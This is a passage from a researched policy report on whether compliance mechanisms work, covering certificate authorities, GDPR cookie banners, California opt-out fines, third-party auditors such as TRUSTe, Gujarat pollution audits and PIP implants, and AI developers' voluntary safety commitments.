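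Size can protect an implementer for the same reason. Browsers could drop Entrust because its customers had many other authorities to choose from. Dropping Let's Encrypt would disrupt much of the web, so a threat to drop it would be less credible. New rules should make removals easier. The maximum lifetime of a certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days by March 2029. Such short lifetimes push owners to automate renewal, which also makes it easier to switch authorities. Since December 2025, authorities have also had to state how they would revoke certificates on a large scale.

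Finally, rival gatekeepers must not accept what one of them refuses. If Chrome blocks a site and other browsers open it, some visitors will switch browser and blame Chrome. This lowers *L* for the site and makes refusing more damaging to Google. The four browser makers avoided this problem by acting together on TLS 1.0. Chrome and Firefox refused Entrust within weeks of each other, so Entrust's customers couldn't solve the problem by recommending another browser.

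### Private rules in few hands

This system gives a handful of companies power over who may do business on the web. Under the Forum's voting rules, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by certificate authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers. Only three browser makers, Apple, Google and Mozilla, voted on the checking rule. Browser makers can also act without the Forum. In 2019 certificate authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about 13 months, and in 2020 Apple announced that it would reject longer ones anyway. Google also has a conflict of interest, because it runs its own certificate authority. Its test for keeping an authority in Chrome is whether the value to users exceeds the risk, which gives it wide discretion.

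Defenders can reply that browser makers are responsible for protecting their users from this danger, and that they use their power unusually openly. Entrust's case took place largely in public, with the evidence, the company's defence and outsiders' criticism on the same web page. Google and Mozilla decided separately, and businesses could override Chrome's block on their own computers. One commenter warned Entrust that if the industry could not regulate itself, governments would have to step in.

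The reply is convincing about Entrust, which had years of warnings and a chance to answer the charges, but it is weaker as a defence of the system. Openness lets outsiders criticise a bad decision, yet it doesn't give a certificate authority an independent body to appeal to. The ZLint study also found that public scrutiny fell mostly on large authorities, while small ones with worse error rates stayed in the root stores.

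## How much do guidance, complaints and fines from regulators change practice?

Guidance alone seems to change little. Websites respond more when a regulator fines a well-known company or a campaign group threatens them with a complaint. Even then, progress is slow. Six years after the GDPR took effect, about 70% of the cookie banners in the longest-running study still didn't offer a choice between accepting and refusing.

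### Replaying old web pages

Past cookie banners are hard to study because they usually disappear when site owners replace them. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs old banners from two public archives, HTTP Archive and the Wayback Machine.

1. They chose up to 500 websites at random from each of 30 European countries, using national address endings such as .fr. This gave them 11,364 sites.
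2. For each of 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024, a browser loaded the archived copy of each page. If one archive lacked a file, the researchers' software looked for it in the other.
3. Another program found the banner, translated its text and classified its buttons.

The main result covers the 2,479 sites where the software found a banner throughout the period. The share of them offering both acceptance and refusal rose from 2.94% (73 sites) to 30.66% (760 sites). The sample is the same at both dates, so the rise can't come from newer sites with better banners joining it.

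In a manual check of 500 sites, the method caught only 53.2% of the banners that people found. HTTP Archive also visits sites from the United States, so it misses banners shown only to Europeans. The researchers argue that the missing banners are spread across many suppliers, so the trend should still hold. The exact level is less certain. Nouwens and colleagues, who visited live sites from Denmark in August and September 2024, found a reject option on the first screen of 45% of banners. That is well above the 30.66% that Dimova's team found, even though Dimova's team also counted reject options on later screens. One likely reason is that Nouwens and colleagues included sites that had added a banner since 2018.

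A reject option is also a poor measure of compliance. Many sites set tracking cookies after a user refuses them, and a reject button can be too faint to notice. Denmark ranks first in both studies for its share of reject options, but twelfth out of 31 countries on the fuller test that Nouwens and colleagues used, which only 17% of Danish banners passed. The test required banners to show "accept" and "reject" equally prominently on the first screen, offer detailed choices and leave optional purposes unticked.

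Vincent Toubiana, who co-wrote the study, works at CNIL, the French data protection authority. The study uses CNIL's fines as its main example of successful enforcement, so its interpretation of them deserves extra scrutiny. Anyone can check the findings against the public archives.

### Countries with guidance also bring more cases

Dimova and colleagues counted the cookie cases for each of 23 countries in GDPRhub, a public wiki run by the Austrian privacy group noyb, and recorded whether each country's regulator had published guidance on banners. The share of banners with a reject option had a correlation of 0.62 with guidance and 0.42 with the number of cases, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

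| Country | Guidance published | Cookie cases | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2020 | 15 | 60.6% |
| Spain | 2019, 2020, 2023 | 74 | 43.2% |
| Slovakia | None listed | None listed | 42.7% |
| France | 2020 | 43 | 42.0% |
| Netherlands | 2019 | 14 | 25.8% |
| Greece | 2020 | 4 | 20.7% |
| Poland | None listed | 2 | 20.3% |
| Lithuania | None listed | None listed | 14.1% |

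On average, 38% of banners had a reject option in the 13 countries with guidance, compared with 24% in the other ten. But those 13 countries brought 262 of the 287 cases, so the difference doesn't show what guidance achieves without enforcement.

A rough calculation from the study's country table partly separates guidance from cases. The correlation with guidance falls to about 0.52 when the number of cases is held constant, and the correlation with cases falls to about 0.16 when guidance is held constant. Guidance therefore looks like the stronger influence, but 23 countries are too few to be sure. Regulators may also be more likely to publish guidance in countries where people already care about privacy.

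Both measures are crude. The count of cases gives a huge fine the same weight as a small one. The measure of guidance ignores what the guidance says, even though Dimova and colleagues read the Italian guidance as discouraging sites from making refusal as easy as acceptance. Slovakia did well with neither guidance nor cases, and they suggest that enforcement elsewhere may have spilled over.

### Why another study found no effect of fines

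Nouwens and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from a far larger sample, the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 31 countries (fewer in the smallest ones). Guidance raised the compliance rate by only 2.8 percentage points and explained 0.8% of the variation between sites, while the choice of consent management platform explained 17.8%. A history of fines made no detectable difference.

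The two sets of results can both be right. Dimova's team correlated national averages, which leave out the variation among sites within a country. Guidance can be associated with a higher national average and still be a very weak predictor of whether a particular site complies. Nouwens and colleagues also used the stricter test.

The study would also miss effects that cross borders. If a Belgian site adds a reject button because France fined Google, the comparison counts the improvement as Belgium's, which makes the French fine look less effective. The researchers warn that no complete list of fines exists and that their result does not prove that fines don't work.

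The 17.8% is probably too high. The regressions appear to include all 270,369 sites on the researchers' list, although only 169,901 had a banner. A site without a banner has neither a platform nor a compliant banner, so including such sites makes platforms look more influential. Compliance still differs greatly between platforms when only their own banners are compared. It was 65% for banners from Shopify, which runs online shops, and 4% for those from Osano.

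### France before and after the fines

The timing of events in France is better evidence of the effect of guidance than any comparison between countries. CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to follow it. Dimova and colleagues found no jump in the use of reject buttons after the recommendation or after the deadline.

On 31 December 2021 CNIL fined Google €150 million and Meta €60 million for not offering a reject button alongside "accept". The researchers report that 16% more French websites were compliant by March 2022, and an additional 22% by September. They suggest that some website owners reacted to the ruling at once, while others waited until April, when Google announced it would redesign its banner. Google made the change across the EU.

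French websites had the guidance for well over a year without marked improvement, then improved within months of the fines. This is good evidence that guidance alone wasn't enough, but the recommendation may have made the fines more effective, because site owners worried by the fines already had instructions to follow.

The French sample is also small, with only 81 sites that had a banner throughout. By September 2024, 34 of them had a reject option. Other pressures were growing at the same time, including a campaign of complaints by noyb. The fines also didn't produce an obvious wave of reject options across Europe. Reject options spread fastest overall in 2022 and 2024, but only France, the Czech Republic and Slovakia individually followed that pattern.

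A separate study supports the idea that site owners react to news of enforcement. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2026) tracked 2,400 websites for nine months. After enforcement announcements, visible "Reject all" buttons became an estimated 9.3 percentage points more common, and pre-ticked boxes 4.8 points less common. Guo found no sign that the trends had diverged before the announcements. The paper doesn't name the announcements, so it can't show whether large fines work better than small ones.

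### noyb's 500 warnings

Complaints can put pressure on many more sites than fines do. In May 2021 noyb took action over about 500 websites that used banners from OneTrust, one of the largest consent platforms. It contacted the owners before filing formal complaints, so they had a chance to fix their banners.

Dimova and colleagues report that 42% of the sites had fixed their issues by August. That figure is doubtful, because the noyb announcement they cite for it is about filing 422 formal complaints, which would leave only about one site in six without a complaint. The 42% may instead be the share of individual violations that owners had fixed, since an owner could fix one violation on a site and leave another.

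In the archived pages, which provide a separate check, the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, by which time noyb had sent a second round of complaints. The French fines, issued in the same period, may have caused some of this rise. By 2024 the share had reached only 49%, so most of the increase came during the period of complaints and fines.

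The warnings from noyb probably worked better than the plain notices about faulty encryption that Zeng and colleagues sent, which had only a small effect. Each warning came with the threat of a complaint to a regulator, and adding a button is easier than reconfiguring a server. But noyb had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the sites would have changed anyway.

The fines and complaints suggest that a few visible cases can change practice on many sites that the regulator never contacts. But they don't make most sites comply. Dimova and colleagues counted 287 cases in 23 countries, while Europe has millions of websites, so the owner of a small site can reasonably expect never to hear from a regulator.

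### Platforms left the choice to their customers

Consent platforms could have spread the improvement much faster. The share of sites in Dimova's sample that used one grew from 11.6% in 2018 to 40.3% in 2024, and three companies supplied 62% of those sites. If one of these companies had required a reject button, thousands of banners would have changed at once.

Dimova and colleagues credit site owners, rather than consent platforms, with the improvement in cookie banners. This is mainly because reject options spread in a similar way on sites with and without a platform, and because no major platform's banners all became compliant, even for new customers. In 2024, 55% of banners from Cookiebot had a reject option, as did 49% from OneTrust, 13% from a free tool called Cookies Consent, and 27% of those that sites built themselves.

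The evidence shows what platforms failed to do more clearly than whether they had any influence. Cookiebot's biggest improvement came between June 2020 and December 2021, before the French fines, and a change in its default settings could have contributed. Even an improved default may not reach every site, because owners can change the settings.

Consent platforms have a commercial reason to let customers design banners as they like. Websites earn more from advertising when visitors accept tracking, and some platforms sell tools for testing which banner design gets the most consent. Regulators usually act against the website's owner rather than the platform, so a platform that allows non-compliant banners takes little risk. Dimova and colleagues recommend holding platforms legally accountable. A regulator could then change many sites through one company, much as browser makers did by dropping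 support for old encryption.

### A refusal signal with a law behind it

California has tried an approach that doesn't depend on the banner. Global Privacy Control is a setting in a browser or browser extension that sends every site the user visits a request not to sell or share their data. Businesses covered by California's privacy law have to obey it, whereas advertisers ignored Do Not Track, an earlier signal that worked in much the same way.

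The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) contains the state's rules, with proposed amendments. A business must treat a user's opt-out signal as a valid request to opt out, and can't demand more information before acting on it. The signal overrides any earlier permission the user gave that business to share their data, though the business may point out the conflict.

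A regulator can test compliance by sending the signal and watching which trackers load. The agency, now known as CalPrivacy, announced several penalties in November 2026:

- **Polaris** agreed to pay $910,986. The company had ignored browser signals, and its "Decline All" button still set off a tracker belonging to Meta, according to De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*.
- **Hertz** agreed to pay $1.55 million and the retailer Filson $218,000. Both had failed to honour customers' opt-outs, as Digital Compliance Bureau's *California Opt-Out Fines* explains.
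- **FedEx** agreed to pay nearly $3 million over claims that it had shared visitors' data with advertisers without telling them or letting them opt out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*.

These cases show that the regulator can catch companies that ignore an opt-out, but they don't show how many other companies comply. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) says that opt-out signals "have yet to be adopted broadly" but gives no compliance rate.

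The researchers compared tracking on popular websites in ten countries and found the most in Australia and the United States, where they measured from California. Both places allow tracking until the user objects. A set of globally popular sites contacted 50.5% fewer trackers on average when visited from the EU countries in the study, where sites need consent first. Global Privacy Control helps only people who turn it on, but this result suggests that the EU's rule protects even people who never change a setting, despite the many breaches. Other differences between the countries may also contribute to the result.

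More people will soon be able to send an opt-out signal, because California's Opt Me Out Act requires browser makers to offer a setting for it from 1 January 2027, according to Cookie Gate's *GPC Signal Handling*. CalPrivacy (2026) began work on new rules on 4 December. The rules would name Global Privacy Control and require businesses to act on a signal before they load trackers that sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

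### The EU's missing browser signal

The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. Article 88b would have required websites to honour a machine-readable choice sent by the browser, so people could have set their preference once instead of answering a banner on every site. Dimova and colleagues support the idea because it would leave less room for manipulative designs and make regulators' work easier.

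Member states removed the article from their draft in June 2026. According to noyb's account in PPC Land, Germany, France and Poland had pushed for the removal, and Google had lobbied against the signal. France thus opposed a measure that could have automated part of what its own regulator had fined companies for not doing. In noyb's *Open Letter* that September, 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics called for an end to cookie banners.

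The Council, which represents the member states, left the article out of the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October. Its text would instead exempt six purposes from consent and make websites wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), though sites could still design their own banners.

None of this is law yet. Parliament has not adopted its position and could still try to restore the signal. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date for that position. Even if the signal returns, regulators would have to check that companies obey it.

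## Does certification by an outside auditor close the gap?

Certification can close the gap if the auditor doesn't depend on the organisation it audits and someone re-checks the auditor's work. Few arrangements meet both conditions. Regulators can inspect only a small share of the organisations they oversee, so they often leave the rest to outside auditors, whom the organisations usually choose and pay. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired this way reported that 7% of industrial plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. The true figure was 59%, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

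### Why organisations adopt rules they don't follow

The idea of symbolic compliance goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that many organisations adopt formal structures, such as departments, policies and procedures, because the law, professions and public opinion expect it, rather than to help coordinate the work, as sociologists had generally assumed. A firm with a safety department looks responsible and can defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the department prevents accidents.

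The expected structure often conflicts with efficient work. The organisation may then "decouple" the two, keeping the official policy while its staff work in whatever way suits the job. It also avoids close inspection, which would expose the mismatch, and everyone relies on good faith instead. Decoupling is easiest where outsiders can't judge the product. For example, it is harder to check what a school has taught its graduates than to inspect a car.

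In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In "policy–practice" decoupling, an organisation has a policy but doesn't carry it out. In "means–ends" decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its goal. They argue that the second kind has become more common and does more damage, because organisations now face strong pressure to show that they follow their policies. Organisations respond with more internal bureaucracy and constant reforms, which often divert resources from their main goals.

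An auditor can detect policy–practice decoupling by comparing the policy with the work. Means–ends decoupling is harder to catch, because an auditor who checks only whether staff follow the procedure will find nothing wrong.

### When courts accept the paperwork

Lauren Edelman adds in *Working Law* (2016) that firms can influence what the law itself means. American civil rights law forbids discrimination at work but is vague about what employers must do to prevent it. Employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and diversity training. Judges gradually began to treat these measures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether the measures worked.

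*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that this deference grew over time in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined who won. In one of its examples, an employer's procedure required a woman to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. The court acknowledged the problem but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

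The employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower for each measure a judge accepted without scrutiny. The drop was nearly as large as for a measure the judge had examined and found adequate.

These figures don't prove that the deference decided the cases. A judge may reach a decision first and cite the policy afterwards. Employers with such policies may also have discriminated less, and court opinions can't show whether they did. The link is less likely to come from conservative judges looking for an excuse to side with employers, because it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees.

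Some such measures do have an effect. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that hiring and promotion targets bring more women and minorities into management when someone holds the employer to them. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues that turning legal duties into management procedures is not always harmful.

A certificate could mislead a court, regulator or customer in the same way, since it gives them a reason not to look further.

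### The seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

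| Popular websites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman attributes the TRUSTe result to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer attracts mainly the people it was meant to exclude. A dubious website has a lot to gain from looking safe. If the certifier doesn't check closely, the dubious site can get a seal as easily as an honest one. For a seal to be good news about a site, honest sites must be more likely to have it:

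P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the left side was 0.17% and the right side was 0.38%, so a visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Such a seal can survive for years if its first holders were reputable and visitors are slow to notice that later holders are less trustworthy. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites listed in January 2006. This comparison assumes that the early members behaved the same way in 1998 as they did when SiteAdvisor rated them.

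TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. The company said that 12% of applicants failed to get a seal, and that every successful site had to change something first. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out was on its customer list by mistake and had never been certified.

The reply points to a real limit of the study. Certification could have improved every site that applied and still left the group worse than average, so the comparison doesn't show that the seal made anyone's behaviour worse. SiteAdvisor, which had Edelman on its advisory board, also tested for things TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict, such as spyware in downloads. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and in that sense it was misleading. TRUSTe-certified sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more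 ways to fail the tests.

*Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security* (Listokin, 2015), a later study, is less conclusive. It examined the 10,000 most visited websites and found some evidence that certified sites went on to have worse privacy and security than similar uncertified ones, but the result depended on the measure of privacy.

BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more thoroughly and required a good record of handling complaints. Edelman credits this for its better figures, but the evidence is weak. At the average rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy. The actual number was three, and the difference could be chance. Edelman says the good result also holds among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, but his estimate for BBBOnLine there is negative and, again, not statistically significant.

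When BBBOnLine stopped accepting new applicants to its privacy certification programme, it had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog. Careful checking is slow and expensive, and applicants can go to a less thorough certifier instead.

According to the FTC, the consumer protection agency that later took action against accessiBe, TRUSTe also skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual reviews of sealholders between 2006 and January 2013. The company settled in 2014 for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The final order (FTC, 2015) forbids it to misrepresent its certification process.

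### Certified firms that carry out the standard, and those that don't

Many firms hold certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, or ISO 14001, on environmental management. Both standards cover how a firm runs itself, as does ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI. ISO 14001 requires a firm to adopt an environmental policy, set its own objectives, keep records and review its progress. It sets no limit on emissions, so a plant can meet the standard and still pollute heavily.

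Some evidence favours certification. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported that American plants with ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than plants without it. In a 2010 study, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive than similar companies that didn't, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster.

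Neither study could assign certificates at random. Well-managed firms may be more likely to seek certification, which would be the reverse of what happened at TRUSTe. A plausible reason is that adopting a management standard takes real work, which is harder for a badly run firm.

Averages also hide large differences among certified firms. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared ISO 14001 plants by how thoroughly they had implemented the standard. Plants that had implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly, although both groups held the same certificate.

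Customers seem to influence how fully a certified firm follows a standard. Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed ISO-certified firms in China for a 2006 article and found that firms carried out the standard more fully when their customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to punish failures. This suggests that a buyer who also inspects the supplier gets more from a certificate than one who relies on it alone.

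### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's pollution audits allowed a rare direct test of whether auditors' incentives matter. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator.

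The regulator considered the audit reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review, even though the rules for auditors looked strict. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type. Auditors could charge so little only by skipping some of the measurements.

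Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who re-checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% |
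| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a higher fee |

Auditors knew that the colleges would repeat a fifth of their readings, but not which ones. In the second year, the researchers scored each auditor on the difference between their readings and the colleges'. They divided each difference by the usual spread of readings for that pollutant so they could average across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

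To measure honesty under the existing system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the other half, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a much lower reading or a breach.

Under the new rules, false reports of this kind were 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new ones. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

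The plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Honest reports put those plants at risk of such penalties, but the reports might have changed nothing if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

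About 70% of plants submitted a report in each year under the new system, much the same as under the old rules.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on each other. An auditor paid a higher fee but never re-checked could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting work, even with some re-checking. Some non-randomized evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

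The results may not carry over to other industries or countries. The experiment also depended on an unusually willing regulator. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator approved the changes and had staff on the study team.

### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. EU law required a "notified body" to assess the implants before they went on sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national governments authorise to assess risky products, and some will assess AI systems. A manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

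TÜV examined PIP's quality system and the implant's design documents. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. TÜV did not test the implants or look at PIP's business records.

French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

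Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved gel. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages.

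National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in another patient's case in 2020 it held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. TÜV has maintained that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it too.

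The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices required notified bodies, the organizations that assess manufacturers, to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test product samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body.

### Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

Legislators have generally avoided changing who pays auditors. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the auditors of American public companies, but the companies still hire and pay them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

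Re-checks are easier to introduce and may produce much of the benefit. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their licences under the old rules, but the threat had little effect because hardly anyone repeated their measurements. Anyone with access to the evidence can re-check it. The missing link in Entrust's certificates was discovered because an outsider could examine them, whereas nobody outside PIP could examine its silicone.

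An audit also depends on what the auditor is able to see. TÜV saw documents and a factory that had prepared for its visit, so it could vouch for little else. In Gujarat, visits were announced even under the new rules, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly on the day of the audit. The colleges' surprise visits reduced that problem for the readings they repeated.

Liability could give a certifier a reason to turn away a bad applicant's fee. TRUSTe had little to lose from a mistake, since it told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certifications. Benjamin Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they are negligent. Certifiers would then probably charge more and certify fewer applicants. Liability also works slowly, as PIP's patients learned, and its force depends on what the rules require the auditor to examine, since a certifier can answer that it had no duty to test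 the product.

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can report only on what the standard covers. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution, the harm the law was meant to reduce, so more truthful reports led to cleaner plants. An equally honest ISO 14001 auditor could confirm that a plant keeps good records of its emissions and reviews them every year, even if the emissions stay the same.

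## Do AI developers keep their voluntary safety commitments?

AI developers have often kept promises to publish something, such as a safety policy, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they keep their other promises. For example, only a developer's own staff can see how well it guards its models against theft, whereas anyone can check a website for missing image descriptions or unwanted cookies. Most studies of AI developers' commitments therefore measure what companies disclose.

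### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's announcement (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023) said independent experts would carry out part of the safety testing. But the reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

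Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. The commitments don't define what counts as keeping them, so the researchers split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, one promise was to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The three indicators for this promise were whether each company stored its weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it.

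A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had met the indicator by the end of 2024. The team ignored leaks, news reports and outside tests. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The last column of the table, which is not part of the study, gives a judgement on whether a company could keep the promise without the public knowing.

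| Commitment | Average score | Could a company keep it silently? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Hardly |
| Report models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% | No |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Partly |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% | Yes |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack the model to find flaws (red-teaming) | 35% | Yes |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% | Partly |
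| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Hardly |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Yes |

The paper gives two averages for weight security because its text lists Palantir among the companies with 0%, while its table of scores gives Palantir 100%. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that the company kept the promise. The company may have broken it, kept it without saying so, or had no models it applied to. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. The 53% is therefore the share of indicators with public evidence behind them, and companies may have met more.

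This matters most for weight security, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that Anthropic said it had an insider-risk programme, and that OpenAI and Microsoft described how they controlled access. Other companies could probably disclose as much without much danger. Even so, the low score is weak evidence that companies protect their weights badly.

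Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders. These zeros are stronger evidence of broken promises. A reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company that hasn't announced one for its AI systems has almost certainly not kept the commitment. Companies also break the public reporting commitment if they don't publish, and only five earned the point for publishing safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

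Some of these companies could reply that they had nothing to report. The first seven signatories' commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, which may not always have been powerful enough to be covered.

The points can also be too generous. Eight companies got full credit for marking audio and images even though they made no models that produce either. Without those points, the overall average falls to about 50%. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Unlike an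 accessibility scan, which gives a lower bound on failures, these scores give neither a lower nor an upper bound.

Judging the evidence was also difficult. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the pairs. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but about half of the final answers were "yes", and two people answering at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as "advancing privacy".

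The researchers didn't always accept some companies' own accounts of how they had kept the commitments. Meta said it had shared safety information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but didn't say that these covered its AI systems. Six of the first seven signatories answered questions from *MIT Technology Review* in 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

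The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show whether they changed what the companies did. The six companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. They may take safety more seriously, or they may just publish more. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment.

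### The Seoul commitments

Governments also sought promises at international summits. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not let Britain's AI Safety Institute do so by late April 2024.

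At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would:

- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't do so;
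- tell the public how it was carrying out these promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree.

Companies could change their approach later if they published their reasons.

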